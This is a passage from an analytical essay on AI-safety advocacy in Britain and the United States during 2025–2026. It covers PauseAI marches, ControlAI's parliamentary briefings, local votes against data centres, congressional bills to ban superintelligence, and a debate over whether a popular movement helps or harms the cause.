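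Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, points out that Anthropic's chief executive had endorsed a slowdown only days before the September march. A split among powerful people ought to encourage protest, yet the crowd was smaller than in July. This march was on a Thursday morning and the other two were on Saturdays, which may explain much of the difference. In London, hundreds of people marched again in November.

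### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI's staff meet legislators one at a time, explain the extinction risk from AI and ask them to sign a public statement. lgonza (2026) reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that ControlAI began this work in Britain in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and gained 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. Almost half the politicians it met who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

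A comparison of ControlAI with eight other British campaigns found it among the fastest at gaining supporters. If we count only members of the Westminster parliament, ControlAI gained about 70 supporters a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 a year, while the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, gained 87 in its first year. The Big Ask climate campaign gained almost 120 a year, although those MPs only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion. ControlAI was not the fastest, but it had a small staff and a subject that most politicians had never considered.

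ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, but lgonza estimates that these produced only five to ten of the signatures the campaign collected. The rest came mostly from meetings. A small professional team can apparently get politicians to sign something without a mass movement.

Signing the statement also carried little political risk for most politicians. Its signatories called superintelligence a security threat, but they asked the government only to keep "its promise" of binding rules on the most powerful AI, not to impose a ban. A Labour MP could sign it without contradicting Labour policy. Stan reports that the signatories of the September 2026 letter, who included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wanted the prime minister to support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would prohibit superintelligence. They also wanted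 Britain to seek an international agreement while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. More than 70 people signed, so a good number of politicians were willing to go beyond the original statement.

The government refused. Sobel had introduced his bill under a procedure for backbenchers, and such bills very rarely become law without government support. ControlAI had concentrated on ordinary members of parliament, while AI companies had concentrated on ministers. Official records for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. lgonza warns that these figures aren't directly comparable. Still, Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict this imbalance, and signatures from backbenchers do little to correct it.

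Results elsewhere suggest that the method can also work outside Britain. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) reports that one employee in Canada has briefed more than 135 legislators since July 2025, almost a third of the parliament, and that over 40 publicly support a similar statement. ControlAI (2026) says its work also led to a series of parliamentary hearings there. In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 "members of Congress and staff", but most of these must be staff, because it had met only 18 members by spring 2026.

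### Why did opponents of data centres win?

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). Voters decided against the data centres in 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters sided against the developers, who won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts thirteen states, probably because it includes other kinds of measure.

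These figures make success look easier than it is. More than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so somebody had already organised a campaign and collected signatures. The figures also leave out towns where nobody objected or where opponents gave up, because those towns held no vote.

According to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), voters were mainly concerned about electricity costs, land use and local control. All ten Ohio cities and villages supported by a group called Conserve Ohio wrote restrictions on data centers into their charters. Some Ohio towns were rejecting an existing proposal, but others had none and acted because of what they had seen happen to their neighbours. This is more evidence that people will act on a harm they only expect, although this one was easy to picture because everyone gets an electricity bill.

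They did need the power to refuse. Residents of Memphis, Tennessee, complained of pollution from a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI had built with little public oversight. They had a stronger grievance than the Ohio towns but no vote on the project, and xAI kept it running. In Chandler, Arizona, where residents were worried about bills and water, the city council could say no, and Quartz reports that it did so unanimously. But people who have the power to refuse don't always use it, as Harwood shows.

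So opponents of data centres won because they had both a harm they could picture and an official or a ballot that could stop the project. A handful of towns is too few to show exactly how much each contributed, but Kolb also found that opponents of established nuclear programmes did better where institutions gave them more chances to obstruct. Campaigners against extinction risk have neither advantage, because most people can't easily picture the harm and no town can vote on whether a company trains a more capable model.

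The local bans probably have little effect on frontier AI. To use invented numbers, if a developer's computing power doubled every year and local opposition permanently kept it a fifth lower than it would otherwise have been, the developer would reach any given level about four months late. A developer short of computing power could also serve fewer customers to keep training its best models.

Statewide bans would be harder to avoid. Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause on building data centres. Georgia matters much more because companies are building many data centres there. But a company can still move to another state or country, and lower electricity bills or a better site would satisfy many of the people who voted against data centres in November.

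### Two votes of confidence that campaigners didn't win alone

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped American states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze, a serious defeat for the AI companies that had wanted it.

Leicht attributes the result to widespread public support for regulation, which the conservative activist Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn used to pressure their own party. He says PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with Bannon's. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, and governors dislike losing power to Washington on any subject. The vote is good evidence that elite allies with public support can defeat the industry, but it provides very little evidence about campaigns on extinction risk.

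The alliance did not last either. Blackburn had wanted to protect children and the musicians of her home state, Tennessee. In March 2026 she released a draft national AI law that would itself override state laws (ethanelasky, 2026, *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*).

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, is much closer to what campaigners want. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a federal agency to enforce the rules. Congress hasn't passed it. ethanelasky lists six other proposals, on subjects such as incident reporting and emergency shutdowns, and considers the ban far more ambitious than any of them.

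Campaigners may well have influenced Sanders. According to Transformer, he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at their institute in Berkeley in February 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions a widely watched video he made with another safety advocate, Jeffrey Ladish. These contacts came before the bill and could have contributed to it, but Sanders has opposed the power of billionaires throughout his career and had his own reasons to take on AI companies.

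The marches deserve less credit for the growing demand in Congress for AI rules. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) connects that demand with warnings from two Anthropic researchers. It was published on 11 September, six days before the San Francisco march.

*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counts 42 senators and 120 representatives in the incoming Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Amram had an AI model grade the statements, then checked nearly all the senators himself but fewer of the representatives, so the House figure is less reliable. Taking the risk seriously also falls far short of voting for a ban.

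### Leicht's case against building a movement

Leicht published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in 2025, soon after the freeze was defeated. He supports regulating AI, but he thinks a popular movement would make good rules less likely, for four reasons.

The first is that the right demands keep changing. A rule that makes sense for one generation of AI may be useless for the next, and a demand to pause at the level of GPT-4 would already have been unworkable when he wrote. A few experts can change their minds quickly, but members of a movement commit to a particular demand and tend to see a change as a betrayal. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union succeeded by uniting people with very different motives behind one demand, but nobody could then redirect them to another cause.

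He also argues that a movement could not tell whether it was making progress. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and turn to speed limits if seat belts aren't enough, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories could make things worse, for example if a company stopped releasing its most advanced models but kept using them internally.

Without a measure of progress, the movement would be easy to capture. To attract enough people, organisers would have to appeal to worries about jobs or the environment, or to a general dislike of technology companies. Leicht expects these more popular complaints to take over. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that did nothing about the main danger.

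Finally, Leicht thinks a movement would damage the support that already exists. Senators took opposition to the freeze seriously because it seemed spontaneous, which suggested that many other voters felt the same way. If the movement's opponents could show that well-funded groups had organised such opposition, politicians might dismiss all of it, including the genuine part. Protesters' mistakes would also harm the reputation of experts who work with officials. Leicht accepts that radical groups sometimes help moderate ones, but only if people can tell them apart, which is difficult when they share donors.

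He would prefer separate groups with narrow causes. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. If such a group failed or changed direction, it would do less harm to everyone else.

### Have events supported him?

PauseAI rallies its members behind the word "pause" and leaves the details to policy organisations. It dropped its GPT-4 threshold early in 2025 without any obvious split, though it was small at the time. Leicht also wrote that AI safety had no single goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union. That is no longer true, since ControlAI, Sobel and Sanders all want to ban superintelligence.

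The details of a bill still matter, and few marchers will follow them. ethanelasky describes draft language that would allow only for-profit companies to become licensed evaluators of AI systems. That might exclude non-profit groups such as METR, which already do this work. A bill with that clause could look like a victory to people who had campaigned for independent testing.

Leicht's point about progress still holds. Campaigners can now count signatures and ballot measures, but they can't tell from either whether the danger has fallen. For example, Google released a new frontier model in the same month that voters approved 40 local measures against data centres.

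The evidence on capture is mixed. The London march and PauseAI's recruitment in Australia suggest that many newcomers care more about other complaints. But anger about data centres grew without PauseAI's help, so staying out of popular politics wouldn't have prevented it. PauseAI argues that someone will organise people's worries about AI anyway, and that it should be a group that cares about extinction. Similarly, Alex McCoy of Humans First says in Transformer that Congress will eventually pass laws on AI, and that whichever groups have organised will shape them.

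Unlike Leicht, Social Change Lab doesn't regard mixed motives as a weakness. It thinks successful leaders unite people with scattered complaints. Its later research suggests that autonomous weapons could unite people worried about AI. Transformer reports its finding that these weapons are the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. They already worry people, and they also raise the question of whether humans will stay in control. But Social Change Lab's own trial found that environmental harms made people most willing to act.

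Some critics fear a more deliberate kind of capture, in which skilled politicians or companies take over a movement that amateurs have built. They point to the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created it in 1887 to regulate American railways, but by some accounts the railways later used it to limit competition. AI companies could similarly set up a safety body, persuade governments to let it decide who may do advanced research, and then have it approve their own research.

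PauseAI says it can guard against being diverted with a precise demand, independence from political parties and members who know what to look for. When a volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a colleague who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies could use them to look responsible without changing anything. That is reassuring, but resisting a company with lawyers and lobbyists would be much harder. So far, Sanders, the most experienced politician to take up the cause, has kept the ban on superintelligence at the centre of his bill, which someone trying to divert the movement would be unlikely to do.

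Leicht's warning about existing support has partly come true. In a letter organised by Humans First, more than 60 of President Trump's supporters, including Bannon, asked him to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some of Trump's allies wondered whether the group was "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign, because effective altruists had helped to start it. Safety groups have also exposed themselves to criticism by paying for social media posts. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship that required online creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society.

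There is no sign yet that these suspicions have destroyed the wider support. Large majorities still wanted independent safety standards in the autumn of 2026, and more politicians were speaking about catastrophic risk than before. Support might have grown faster without the suspicions, but nobody can measure that. Unorganised support helped to defeat the freeze in 2025, but it had not been enough to get a major AI safety law through Congress by the end of 2026.

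The most serious test of guilt by association was a petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who was allegedly trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters. He had written about extinction risk and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

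Leicht had predicted that opponents would use a movement's worst moments against everyone who works on AI safety. But ControlAI kept gaining signatories after the attack, and within five months more than 70 British politicians had backed a ban on superintelligence. Transformer argues that organised politics makes violence less likely because it gives frightened people something else to do, and notes that decades of climate activism produced little violence against oil executives. One attack can't settle that argument. The suspect had found a peaceful organisation, but his 34 messages in two years suggest he was never very involved in it.
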